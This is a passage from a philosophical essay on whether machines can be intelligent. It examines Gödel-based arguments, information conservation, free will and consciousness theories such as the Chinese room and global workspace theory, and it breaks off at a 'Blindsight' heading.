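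Mathematicians do better than this, as Robertson could reply. Gödel, whom Chaitin quotes at length, thought they could judge an axiom partly by its success, for instance by whether it has consequences they can verify independently and whether it shortens difficult proofs. But a program can also derive consequences, compare them with calculations and measure the length of proofs.

People also make mistakes about axioms. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. The logician Feferman mentions a subtler mistake in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*. A number is called feasible if someone could actually compute it by counting. One is feasible, and if n is feasible then n + 1 seems to be too. It follows by mathematical induction that every number is feasible,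 which is absurd.

### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. As Feferman presents it, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that a human mind can establish.
2. Its output is then the list of theorems of some formal system S.
3. Gödel's recipe gives a sentence G, which amounts to "S does not prove G".
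4. If S is consistent, S does not prove G, so the machine never produces it.
5. But a person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
6. So the mind can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning applies to any other proposed machine. Lucas thought this removed perhaps the most compelling argument against human freedom, that science requires us to regard people as automata. The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he made the more modest claim that mathematicians do not find mathematical truth by using "a knowably sound algorithm".

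The problem is in the fifth step. A person can see only that G is true if S is consistent, and a machine can establish that too. Feferman notes that Peano arithmetic proves this conditional statement. To conclude that G is true, a person also has to know that S is consistent, and S contains everything that a human mathematician could ever prove, unlike a familiar textbook system.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to know that even a simple system is consistent. He takes Peano arithmetic and adds the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture that the Clay Institute has offered a million dollars to resolve. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture were false, a finite calculation would show it, and Peano arithmetic could carry out that calculation. So anyone who can tell whether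 the system is consistent can settle the Riemann Hypothesis.

Lucas and Penrose could reply that they mean an idealised mind with unlimited time, which might eventually settle the question. Koellner answers that a mind able to tell whether any given system is consistent would already have a power that no machine has. Assuming that people have this power therefore assumes what Lucas and Penrose set out to prove.

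Koellner then makes the idealisation explicit by assuming a mind that knows every logical truth, draws every valid inference, is never wrong, and knows what it knows. William Reinhardt proved that these assumptions are consistent with the mind being a Turing machine, although it could not know which Turing machine it is. Timothy Carlson later proved that such a mind could even know that it is some Turing machine. Koellner concludes that the early Lucas–Penrose argument fails even for a mind this powerful. He leaves a second argument of Penrose's for a separate paper. Feferman reports that this argument has also met with detailed criticism, though Penrose continues to defend it.

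Gödel himself claimed only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle. He believed the first but didn't think he had proved it.

Lucas knew about the problem of consistency. He said that people make mistakes but can decide to be consistent by giving up one side of any contradiction they find. Feferman detects "a whiff" of free will in this. But people can follow a policy of correcting errors without knowing that their beliefs are consistent, and a program could follow the same policy. Feferman also describes what he calls the mechanist's empirical defence, which Gödel had anticipated. According to this defence, brain science might one day give overwhelming evidence that the brain is a Turing machine without anyone having proved mathematically that the machine is consistent.

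These arguments have little bearing on real people, because human beings will only ever prove finitely many theorems and a machine can print any finite list. The dispute is about what an idealised mathematician could do with endless time and statements of any length, so it does not identify a task that a real mathematician can perform and a machine cannot.

### Levin on insight

Gödel hoped that mathematicians could keep recognizing new axioms as evident by reflecting on the meaning of their basic concepts, and he thought no machine could imitate this. Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, asks whether any method, mechanical or not, could settle every question of arithmetic in this way.

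Levin starts by showing why Gödel's theorem leaves open whether human insight can do things that algorithms cannot. Random choice can do some of these things easily, such as producing longer and longer strings that no program can compress to half their length. Levin also describes an artificial theory that no mechanical list of axioms can complete, although choosing at random between the two axioms in each of a series of pairs completes it consistently with a probability of 99%.

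Levin proves that random choices don't help for Peano arithmetic. His proof uses a type of number whose best-known example is Chaitin's Ω. Ω is the probability that a standard computer eventually halts when it runs a program whose bits come from coin tosses. The bits of Ω are random, but the first n of them are enough to work out which programs shorter than n bits ever halt. A short program can search for a counterexample to a conjecture and halt if it finds one, so enough bits of Ω would settle the conjecture, given an absurd amount of time.

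Suppose someone answers every arithmetical question that can be stated in n bits, and the answers are consistent with Peano arithmetic, though not necessarily true. Levin proves that the answers must have nearly n bits of mutual information with the first n bits of Ω. By his earlier conservation theorem, neither computation nor random choice can supply this information, except with small probability.

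The theorem holds however the answers were produced, so it applies to human answers too. But it does not rule out a person having some other source of information about Ω. To exclude that, Levin adds the Independence Postulate. If an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate another in the physical world, the two share at most about k + n bits of information. If this is right, all the mathematics ever published contains very little information about the full sequence of arithmetical truths.

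Levin admits he cannot prove the postulate. He argues that science explains complicated processes by simpler ones, and that the simplest it has found are either deterministic or random, neither of which can produce the information. He compares the postulate to the principle that nobody can get power from uniform heat. Someone who believes the mind is a basic source of information that cannot be explained further can consistently reject the postulate.

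The history of mathematics, however, shows no sign of such a source. The standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for almost all current mathematics, fit on a page or two, which is at most a few tens of thousands of bits. A coin tossed once a second produces more bits than that in a day. The bits in the axioms are far more valuable, but K does not measure their value.

### The same test for human proofs

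A single proof shows most clearly how the conservation theorem treats people. Let s be a statement that follows from the axioms of some formal system. A program can go through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, check each one, and stop at the first valid proof of s. Call that proof π(s). Then

K(π(s)) ≤ K(s) + c

where c covers the axioms, the proof checker and the search instructions, and is the same for every s. The search may be wildly impractical. With an alphabet of 100 symbols there are already 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But K ignores running time, so the shortest proof adds only a constant to the information in the statement, however difficult it is to find.

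Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof takes more than a hundred pages. If the theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory, as mathematicians generally believe, its shortest formal proof contains at most a constant amount of information beyond that line. A machine that printed this proof would have added almost nothing in Amigo's sense. If that means the machine did not originate the proof, a person who wrote out the same proof would not have originated it either. Most people would find it absurd to say this of a mathematician like Wiles. Avoiding that conclusion requires accepting that K does not measure origination, in which case the theorem about K does not show that machines cannot originate proofs.

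Wiles did not write the shortest formal proof. His text contains many choices of wording and method, so its K may be much higher. But a program that picked at random among valid proofs would also produce a text with a high K, and nobody would give the program more credit for that.

Amigo might object that Wiles understood what he was doing, while the search program tries strings blindly. That difference is real and may well matter to who deserves credit, but K(π(s)) is the same however someone finds π(s). A mathematician also often decides which statement is worth proving, which may be the more creative part of the work. However, Fermat's statement has a very small K, so choosing it also counts for little by this measure.

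### What is left for free will

Amigo concedes that if prior physical states determine human choices, those choices add no information either. If physics instead includes real chance and some of it affects the brain, human behaviour can add to K, but so can a computer with a physical source of noise.

Premise 3, that computation cannot create information, therefore counts against machine intelligence only if people can do something that is neither determined nor random. The only candidate Amigo offers is libertarian free will, so the contrast between people and machines depends entirely on it.

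Information theory cannot provide evidence that people have free will. A free choice and a coin toss can produce the same string, and Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the string.

This also weakens the most charitable reading of Amigo, on which the premises about information help to show that machines lack free will. If "creating information" has to mean adding something that comes from neither rules nor chance, then a computation does not create information because it consists of rules and chance. People who already believe that free choice is something other than rules and chance will agree that no computation is a free choice, but the theorems do not help to establish this.

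Feferman thinks that mathematics leaves a lot of room for creative freedom, though he knows of no convincing argument that people have genuine free will. At each step of a proof, the rules allow many different moves, and a mathematician has to choose among them. A deterministic machine that tries every permitted move in turn reaches the same theorems, so freedom in choosing the steps does not make any more theorems provable. Feferman suggests that a fixed set of principles may constrain all mathematical reasoning, while mathematicians remain free to introduce new concepts to which the principles apply. His example of feasible numbers shows that this freedom does not guarantee that the new concepts are sound.

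## Free will: what it is and whether intelligence needs it

Suppose a woman gets a job offer from another city, thinks about it for a week, and turns it down because her father is ill. Philosophers disagree about what it would take for her choice to be free.

Libertarians (the term is unrelated to politics here) think she chose freely only if she could have accepted with exactly the same past, the same brain state and the same laws of nature. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws together fix everything that happens. It would leave her only one option, so libertarians reject it and hold that some human choices are undetermined. Compatibilists think she could have chosen freely even if determinism is true. For them it is enough that she weighed her reasons, would have accepted if her father had been well, and acted without coercion or compulsion. Sceptics think nobody has free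 will. Some are determinists, while others, such as the philosopher Derk Pereboom, think that chance events in the brain wouldn't make us free either. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% described themselves as compatibilists.

One's position on free will affects which premises of the argument against machine intelligence one can accept. A compatibilist can easily accept that intelligence requires choosing freely for a purpose, because this means little more than that intelligent agents respond to reasons. But, as Amigo concedes, such choices create no information in a deterministic world. For the compatibilist, whether a machine has free will depends on what that particular machine can do. A sceptic holds that neither machines nor people have free will, so if intelligence requires it, nobody has ever been intelligent.

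Amigo needs the libertarian reading of free will for his claim about information, but it makes his first premise much stronger. No amount of insight or planning would then count as intelligence unless some of the thinker's choices were not determined by the past. Amigo's description of intelligence as choosing well for reasons and ends doesn't support that reading. It sounds convincing because compatibilists could accept all of it.

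### The luck objection

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen devised a thought experiment that shows the main difficulty for libertarians. In it, God rewinds the world a thousand times to the moment before the woman answers, and lets it run on. She has the same character and reasons each time, but she refuses in 700 of the runs and accepts in 300. Nothing about her explains why she refuses in one run and accepts in another, so her choice seems to be a matter of luck.

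Physicists ran into the same problem in the twentieth century. Lloyd (2013) recounts in *A Turing test for free will* that Arthur Eddington and Arthur Compton hoped quantum mechanics would make room for free will, and that Compton imagined the brain amplifying tiny quantum fluctuations. Both later backtracked. Lloyd remarks that when people cannot decide for themselves and toss a coin, the toss determines the choice.

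Robert Kane offers one of the two main libertarian replies. He describes a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane says that she is trying to do both, and that chance settles which effort succeeds. Either way, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Similarly, a man who tries to smash a glass table and succeeds has broken it, even if chance determined whether the glass would break. This is a good reply to the charge that an undetermined choice cannot be the agent's own. But it doesn't explain why she would stop rather than walk on, and a machine with two competing goals and a source of quantum noise would seem to fit Kane's description too.

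Other libertarians say that the agent herself, rather than any event in her brain, causes the choice. Amigo needs agents to have this power, but these libertarians name it without explaining how it works. He would also have to show that people have it and machines lack it.

### A computer with a quantum random number generator

A computer can easily make undetermined choices. Suppose a program considers the same job offer and uses a quantum measurement to choose between refusing, with a 70% chance, and accepting, with a 30% chance. If the outcome of the measurement is undetermined, the program's choice is undetermined too.

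The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen proved a theorem about such measurements. The later version appears in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (Conway and Kochen, 2008). The theorem concerns spin-1 particles. Measuring the square of such a particle's spin along any direction gives 0 or 1, and measuring it along three perpendicular directions always gives two 1s and a 0. No one can assign values in advance to a certain set of 33 directions without breaking this rule somewhere.

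Two such particles can be entangled so that measurements along the same direction agree, then sent to distant laboratories. One experimenter chooses one of 40 perpendicular triples of directions to measure, and the other chooses one of the 33 directions. The laboratories are too far apart for either choice to influence the other particle's response in time. If each particle's response were a function of its past, that function would fix values in advance for all 33 directions, which is impossible. So if the experimenters' choices are not functions of the past, neither are the particles' responses. Conway and Kochen express this by saying that if we have free will, elementary particles have a small share of it too.

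*On some (so-called) paradoxes of quantum physics* (2019) reports that critics have objected that this builds indeterminism into the premises. *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) offers a proof meant not to rely on choice or free will. Lloyd thinks the theorem has less to do with free will than with a conflict between deterministic models of quantum mechanics and special relativity.

For machines, though, the definition matters more than the proof. Conway and Kochen call a response free if it is not a function of the past. By that standard a computer that acts on such measurements acts freely, yet hardly anyone would say that it has free will. Conway and Kochen also don't think that randomness alone accounts for freedom. *Quantum Mechanics* (2010) points out that they define freedom only as the absence of determination, and suggests that experimenters have an active kind of free will while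 particles have at most a passive one. A libertarian needs to explain what makes the experimenters' freedom active, and the theorem doesn't provide that explanation.

### D'Ariano and Faggin's theory

D'Ariano and Faggin propose a theory of consciousness. They define consciousness as a system's experience of its own information and of how it processes that information. They don't derive this from anything simpler, and compare it to the introduction of mass or electric charge in physics.

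They also assume that experience is private, so that nobody could share yours even in principle. Classical information, the kind a computer's memory holds, is never private in this sense, because anyone with access can read and copy it without disturbing it. But measuring an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it, and no procedure can copy it perfectly. They conclude that what we experience must be quantum information.

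They argue that an experience is also definite. Even a blurred view of a coin is a definite experience of a blur. In quantum theory, a pure state is fully definite, while a mixed state can represent an observer's partial knowledge. In their example, a tossed coin under someone's hand shows heads, but an onlooker can only describe it as half heads and half tails. They conclude that a conscious system must always be in a pure state and must change only through operations that keep it pure, which they call atomic.

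Here free will enters. At each step t, an atomic operation acts on the system's state, with classical input from the senses and from memory. It can have several outcomes, and they identify the one that occurs, F_t, with the system's free will. If ω₀ is the initial state and O_t represents the operation with outcome F_t, a whole history of choices has the probability

p(F₁, …, F_t) = ‖O_t … O₁ω₀‖²

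This is the standard quantum rule for a series of measurements. They call a will free if an outside observer's failure to predict it cannot be explained by a lack of knowledge. On their reading of quantum theory, quantum outcomes meet this definition because there was no hidden fact to know. The outcome looks random from outside, but the system itself knows exactly what it is.

The theory also answers a standard puzzle about which collections of particles form a single mind. Two entangled systems form one mind because neither has a pure state of its own. Two systems in separate pure states remain two minds as long as they exchange only classical information.

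Suppose the state of a dieter's mind gives a probability of 0.8 to refusing a slice of cake, and someone sets a quantum random number generator to the same odds. Over a thousand occasions, each will produce about 800 refusals. If the dieter's resolve could raise her total to 950 without changing the odds, the quantum rule would be wrong. But D'Ariano and Faggin say that their principle linking experience to information leaves physics unchanged. If her resolve instead works by changing the state, it only sets the odds, which a program that weighs reasons can also do.

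They could reply that physics fixes only the odds, so each refusal may still be up to her. This reply is consistent, but Pereboom has objected to similar views that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if choices made for reasons kept matching the frequencies that physics predicts for chance events.

The remaining difference is that the dieter experiences her choice, but the theory doesn't clearly rule out that the generator does too. The theory is a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the world rather than something special to brains. A quantum system inside the generator that is in a pure state and undergoes an atomic operation seems to meet the same conditions as the dieter's mind, though on a tiny scale. The ordinary computer that reads the result would not, but a large quantum computer might. So the theory separates quantum systems from classical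 ones, not people from machines.

The evidence that the brain works this way is thin. D'Ariano and Faggin propose experiments but say these would be very hard to do. Lloyd cites work by Max Tegmark indicating that quantum states in the brain lose coherence too fast to play an extended role. Under the theory, an ordinary computer could simulate small conscious processes. The number of multiplications per step grows roughly as d³, where d doubles with every quantum bit, or qubit. For a dozen qubits, d is 4,096 and a step takes about 69 billion multiplications, which a laptop can manage. The simulation would pick its outcomes with random numbers, and an observer would see the same pattern of behaviour as from the conscious process itself.

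### Accounts that let machines qualify

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that useful robots would need free will and could have it in a deterministic world. By free will he meant having choices and being aware of having them. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes worked out what it means for part of a deterministic system to have a choice. The part *can* bring about a result if some sequence of signals from it would do so, even if its own program would never send those signals. A robot at a junction can turn left in this sense even if its program is about to turn it right, but it cannot fly, because no signal to its wheels would lift it off the ground.

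Lloyd concentrates on why decisions feel free. Suppose a predictor could always work out what any decider would do, at least as fast as the decider. A contrary decider could then consult the predictor about its own next decision and do the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Any general method of prediction must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision, even if everything is deterministic. Many particular decisions are still easy to predict. For example, Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe at length, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife knew exactly what he would order.

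In Lloyd's test for free will, a system asks itself four questions. Do I make decisions? Could a computer in principle simulate how I make them? Can I at least partly model my own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can I predict my decisions in advance? A system that can honestly answer yes to all but the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself. Lloyd says a phone's operating system seems to meet the criteria, since it allocates memory and processor time to itself as well as to other programs. The test is easy to pass, and passing it shows at most why a system might feel free. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) looks for something closer to actual freedom, which it calls computational sourcehood. An agent is the source of its decisions in this sense if predicting them requires reproducing almost exactly what goes on inside the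 agent.

List, a philosopher, sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals based on something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from. And its beliefs and goals must control what it does, so that it would have acted differently without them and would act the same way in similar circumstances with them. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether we need to assume that it does to explain its behaviour well. We rarely explain a vote by describing the voter's neurons, for example, and describing a self-driving car's binary operations would be just as unhelpful in explaining why it failed to stop.

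List accepts that the machine's hardware may be deterministic. A delivery robot might be described as being at a junction, with half its battery left, on its way to the station. Billions of states of its circuits fit that description, and some may lead it left and others right. Both turns are therefore possible given the description, even though the exact state of the circuits allows only one. He thinks the description is what matters for free will, in both robots and people.

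List discusses language models, self-driving cars and a military drone that patrols a coast and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. He excludes thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them without mentioning choices. That is fair for the thermostat but doubtful for the chess computer. List says we can treat the chess computer as a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position, but there are more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and in practice people explain a program's moves by saying that it wants to protect its queen. He allows that if we need the program's goals to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the choices. His boundary seems to depend on how much detail the person explaining the machine can handle.

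Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies List's conditions to two agents built around language models. One, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, writes code to carry them out, and revises the code when something goes wrong in the game. The other, Spitenik, is a fictional assassin drone. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain either agent is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that both have what he calls functional free will.

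*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, proposes the term "functional autonomy" instead of "free will" for what he describes. It cites research in which people credited robots with free will only when they thought the robots were conscious. Using a different term would not change Voyager's ability to plan and correct itself.

### What machines might lack

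Cristiano Calì argues that no machine will have a certain kind of free will. In *The cognitive capacity of free will* (2023), he adopts the philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between modest and ambitious free will. Modest free will is roughly the ability to make informed, rational decisions without undue pressure. Ambitious free will also requires that more than one option remain open given everything that has happened so far.

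Calì, in *Free will and algorithms*, accepts that engineers could eventually reproduce the modest kind of free will, and that they can already reproduce chance. He says satellite navigation systems, for example, sometimes try a random route to discover new roads. He uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, to show what is missing. In his view, it was not free when it played the best moves it could find, and it would not have been free if its programmers had made every thirteenth move random. He asks whether it could deliberately play a bad move, as a champion might to let a promising youngster win.

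A program could do this if it had the further aim of encouraging the youngster. Calì could object that somebody else gave it the aim, but that objection concerns where its purposes came from, not whether the future was open. His main argument is that we do not know what ambitious free will is, so we do not know what to reproduce. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could build it on purpose, but engineers who train neural networks regularly produce abilities they could not have specified. Calì is not certain that people have this freedom, and he concedes that if we came to understand it, a sophisticated AI might have it too. That concession is hard to reconcile with his claim that machines can never have it.

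The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a physical difference between brains and computer programs. Anyone with access to a program can save its state, copy it, and run the copy to find out what the original will do. Nobody can do this to a brain at present. If our behaviour depends on fine quantum details, nobody ever will, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Aaronson is interested in events for which even the probabilities are unknowable. A radioactive atom doesn't qualify, since physicists know very precisely how likely it is to decay. The unpredictability would have to come from particles that have carried undisturbed quantum states since the early universe, and the brain would have to amplify those states.

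One could try to give a computer the same freedom by connecting it to a gerbil and letting the animal's movements influence the program. Aaronson replies that the program would work as well if a random number generator replaced the gerbil, whereas a brain may have no part that someone could replace so neatly. He offers this as speculation and remains sceptical of it, but it has the merit that neuroscience and physics could disprove it. It would be odd to make intelligence depend on the result, since people would be no worse at mathematics if scientists learned to copy brains.

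### Manipulation, training and upbringing

Amigo remarks that manipulated action does not express intelligence, which gives another possible reason to exclude machines. He writes that even an instruction to "choose your own goals" is a goal that people have set. On this view, how well a machine responded to reasons would not matter, because its makers gave it the dispositions behind its responses.

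Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. He describes four versions of a man called Plum, who commits a murder after weighing his selfish reasons for it. In the first, neuroscientists produce his reasoning from moment to moment by remote control. In the second, they programmed him at birth to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to do so. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either.

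Mele's cases suggest a different conclusion. In one, a dean has Beth, a relaxed philosopher, brainwashed overnight so that she wakes up with the values of her hard-working colleague Ann. In another, set in a deterministic world, the goddess Diana designs an embryo so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's judgement to replace values she already had, whereas Ernie had no earlier values to replace.

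A language model in its original training is more like Ernie than Beth, because it has no earlier values to override. Its developers also know far less than Diana, since they cannot foresee most of what it will do. Retraining the finished model to change how it responds looks more like what happened to Beth. Parents, too, shape a child's habits long before the child can judge them, but the child can come to question that upbringing and change over the years. Most language models cannot alter their own parameters while in use. They can revise a plan or keep notes, but a lasting change usually needs a developer, though a future design might remove this difference from people.

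Manipulation in these cases threatens the agents' responsibility, or perhaps their claim to credit, but none of them shows that it destroys intelligence. Plum plans his crime competently in all four versions, Beth presumably writes as much good philosophy as Ann does, and Ernie may be a brilliant engineer.

Amigo's remark fits cases like the Mechanical Turk well. This eighteenth-century chess automaton beat many opponents because a strong player was hiding inside, and all the intelligence in its moves was that player's. Pereboom's remote-control version comes close, if the scientists work out each step themselves. Training a machine is different. AlphaZero's developers chose its goal and its learning method, but they could not have chosen its moves, because none of them could play chess that well.

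### Whether solving problems needs freedom

If intelligence includes solving problems well, libertarian freedom, the power to choose differently given exactly the same past and reasons, doesn't seem to help. When the reasons clearly favour one answer, as in a sum or a medical diagnosis, it is the power to get the answer wrong. Kane places free will mainly in torn decisions like the businesswoman's, where the reasons on each side are strong. A scientist may face such a decision when choosing between two promising projects, but if they are equally promising, she would do just as well by tossing a coin.

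The abilities that compatibilists care about are more useful. Checking a proof requires hardly any of them, but keeping a hospital's computers running for a week requires comparing options, noticing when a plan has failed and switching to a better one. A machine that can do this job reliably must have abilities that serve the same purpose, so it has whatever freedom the job requires. The premise that machines have no free will is then false in the only sense relevant to the job.

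Calì grants that purely intellectual processes, such as playing chess or Go and driving, lend themselves to algorithms and don't seem to depend on what carries them out. Amigo objects that a machine that made a great discovery would do so "without originating the purposive standards that guide discovery". Physicists judge a theory by its agreement with measurements, its simplicity and its power to predict something new, but most of them learned those standards from their teachers rather than originating them.

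## Consciousness: whether intelligence depends on it

A machine could have all the freedom its work requires. If Faggin is right, it would still know nothing, because it would experience nothing. Whether it could still be intelligent depends partly on what "conscious" means.

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee or the ache of a bad tooth. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of research on its Claude models, uses a person reading to illustrate access. Her brain adjusts her posture and turns lines and curves into words, but she has no access to how it does this. She does have access to a plan to go shopping, which she can describe, change and reason about.

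The philosopher Ned Block drew this distinction in 1995 because he worried that neuroscientists were measuring access and taking it for experience. In one of his examples, a man deep in conversation notices at noon that a drill is hammering outside, and realises that he has been hearing it for some time. Block thinks the man experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that researchers generally accept that access and experience are two concepts but disagree about whether they are two things. Some hold that once we have explained access, no experience is left to explain.

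The argument against machine intelligence requires two claims: that machines are not conscious, and that nothing can be intelligent without consciousness. The first gets most of the attention, but it is not enough without the second, since a machine that feels nothing might still diagnose diseases and prove theorems. One argument for the second claim is that only a conscious being can grasp what symbols mean. Another is that consciousness plays a role in thinking that nothing else could.

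### The Chinese room

The best-known argument from meaning is John Searle's, published in 1980. Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and the rulebook tells him which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of those he receives. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Suppose they send in a story about a man who is served a badly burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, then ask whether the man ate it. Searle sends out the characters for "no" without understanding the story, the question or his own answer.

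Searle is running a program, and he doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. The same would be true of any other program, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He later argued more abstractly that minds grasp the meanings of symbols, and that working on the symbols' shapes, as programs do, is never enough for that.

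According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

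This answer assumes that any understanding inside Searle's head would have to be his. Memorising the rules might instead give his brain a second mind that he cannot access. If asked in Chinese whether he is hungry, he might write that he has just eaten, while telling a friend in English that he is hungry. Both this and the feat of memory are hard to believe. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so at one operation per second Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word. He could fairly say that speed makes no difference in principle, but our intuitions about such a person are not very reliable.

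The robot reply is to connect the program to cameras and motors, so that its symbol for "hamburger" has some link to actual hamburgers. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, and the symbols he sends out move the robot's arms without his knowing it. He adds, correctly, that anyone who makes the robot reply has already conceded his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough. But his ignorance shows only that he cannot tell what the symbols refer to. If reference depends on how the whole robot interacts with hamburgers, he could not detect it from inside.

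Philosophers have argued about the room for more than forty years without reaching agreement. But Searle stipulates that the room answers every question as well as a native speaker, so his argument cannot show that a machine would fail at anything. He also never claimed that machines in general cannot think. He regarded the brain as a machine, and allowed that an artificial one might understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that a program could supply those powers.

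### Experience, meaning and measurement

Faggin goes further than Searle and holds that experience is what turns symbols into meanings. This fits "the smell of a rose" well but fits "seventeen", "unless" and "mortgage" badly, because those three have no characteristic feel. A woman who has been blind since birth can learn that ripe strawberries are red, that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that drivers must stop at a red light. She may miss part of the word's meaning because she has never experienced red, but if she were a lawyer, she could still argue a case about a driver who ignored the light.

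Faggin could reply that she has plenty of other experiences, including the experience of understanding a sentence, while a computer has none. But he would still need to show that she can use the word "red" correctly because of these experiences, rather than because of the many connections she has learned between "red" and other words and things.

If experience also produced information, the claims about consciousness and about information would support each other. Resende (2022), in *Qualia as physical measurements*, conjectures something similar. Qualia are the qualities of individual experiences, such as the redness of a sunset. Resende treats them as points in an abstract space and a concept as a set of these points. "Alice's red", for example, is the set of all her experiences with some redness. Each concept is a finite amount of classical information, which synapses or computer memories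 can store.

Because the information is finite, only some sets of qualia can be concepts. If an experience belongs to a concept, a finite check must be able to confirm it. Resende compares this to checking whether a mark on a ruler lies strictly between 1 and 2. If it does, a close enough look will confirm it. But if the mark is at exactly 2, no finite amount of looking will rule out that it is just below 2. Mathematicians call sets like this interval open, and the open sets give the space its structure. Resende then adds ways of combining qualia. "Red & blue" is the experience of seeing red and then blue, and "red ∨ blue" is the experience of realising that a flash will be one or the other.

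Resende had already used the same structure to describe physical measurements. He conjectures that the structure fits both because a quale occurs in every physical measurement and every quale is a measurement. Measurements produce classical information, so experience would produce it too.

Amigo could welcome this because it would give conscious beings a physical way to create information, but it would not exclude machines. Resende treats observers as emerging from suitable collections of qualia, and doesn't assume that qualia belong to observers. If a Geiger counter or a camera chip makes measurements, qualia would occur there too. The evidence for the conjecture is also slight, since the same equation can describe physically different things, such as a gently swinging pendulum and some electrical circuits.

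### The function dilemma

Global workspace theory is the best-known theory that gives consciousness a function. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version for the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the brain as a collection of specialised processors that mostly work separately and without awareness. One might recognise faces while another keeps the body upright. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts its contents to all the processors. They can then work together on a task that none could handle alone. Dehaene and Naccache say that being conscious of something is this process, "nothing more, nothing less", so a machine could do it too.

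Conditioning experiments suggest what consciousness does. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone even if they never notice the connection. Dehaene and Naccache report that if the puff comes a second or two after the tone ends, people learn only if they notice the connection. On their account, the brain needs the workspace to hold on to the tone until the puff arrives.

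This leads to a dilemma for anyone who thinks machines lack intelligence because they lack consciousness. If consciousness has a function, researchers can find out what it is and test whether a machine performs it. If it has none, a machine without consciousness loses no ability.

A thought experiment suggests that consciousness may have no function. A philosophical zombie is an atom-for-atom copy of a person, but without conscious experience. David Chalmers, who made zombies famous in the 1990s, argues that they are possible because the idea contains no contradiction, and that experience must therefore be something beyond the physical facts. A zombie's neurons fire exactly as the original person's do, so it solves the same equations and makes the same complaints about a toothache.

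Many philosophers reject this argument. Some think zombies only seem conceivable, just as water without hydrogen might seem conceivable to someone who knew no chemistry. Even if zombies are possible, they have living brains, so their possibility would not show that a computer could match a person. And if experience has no effects, Faggin would have written the same words about the smell of a rose without ever having experienced a smell. He and D'Ariano avoid this result by holding that consciousness helps determine what happens.

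Someone who accepts that experience has no effect on ability can still hold that intelligence is more than ability. On this view, a zombie mathematician proves theorems but isn't intelligent, because it understands none of them. This position is consistent and, like Feser's, one that no improvement in machines could refute. But it gives no reason to expect a machine to misjudge a situation or fail to produce a new idea.

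Someone who thinks consciousness has a function can reply that this function requires living matter. Butlin and colleagues distinguish two versions of this view. In the first, conscious states in animals play roles so intricate that current computer hardware cannot reproduce them. In the second, living cells matter for some reason beyond the functions they perform. Only the first version predicts a difference in ability, because under the second a computer could perform every function and lack only conscious experience.

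If neurons contribute something to thinking that computers cannot, we should expect computers to show a deficit like the one dialysis leaves. A dialysis machine filters blood without living cells, but it doesn't replace the hormone that healthy kidneys release to stimulate red blood cell production, so patients often become anaemic and need separate treatment. Defenders might say that neuroscience is too young to identify the deficit in computers, and they may be right, but until someone does, they have no particular failure to point to. A machine might also get the same result as neurons by a different method, as a pocket calculator adds differently from a schoolchild.

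### Blindsight

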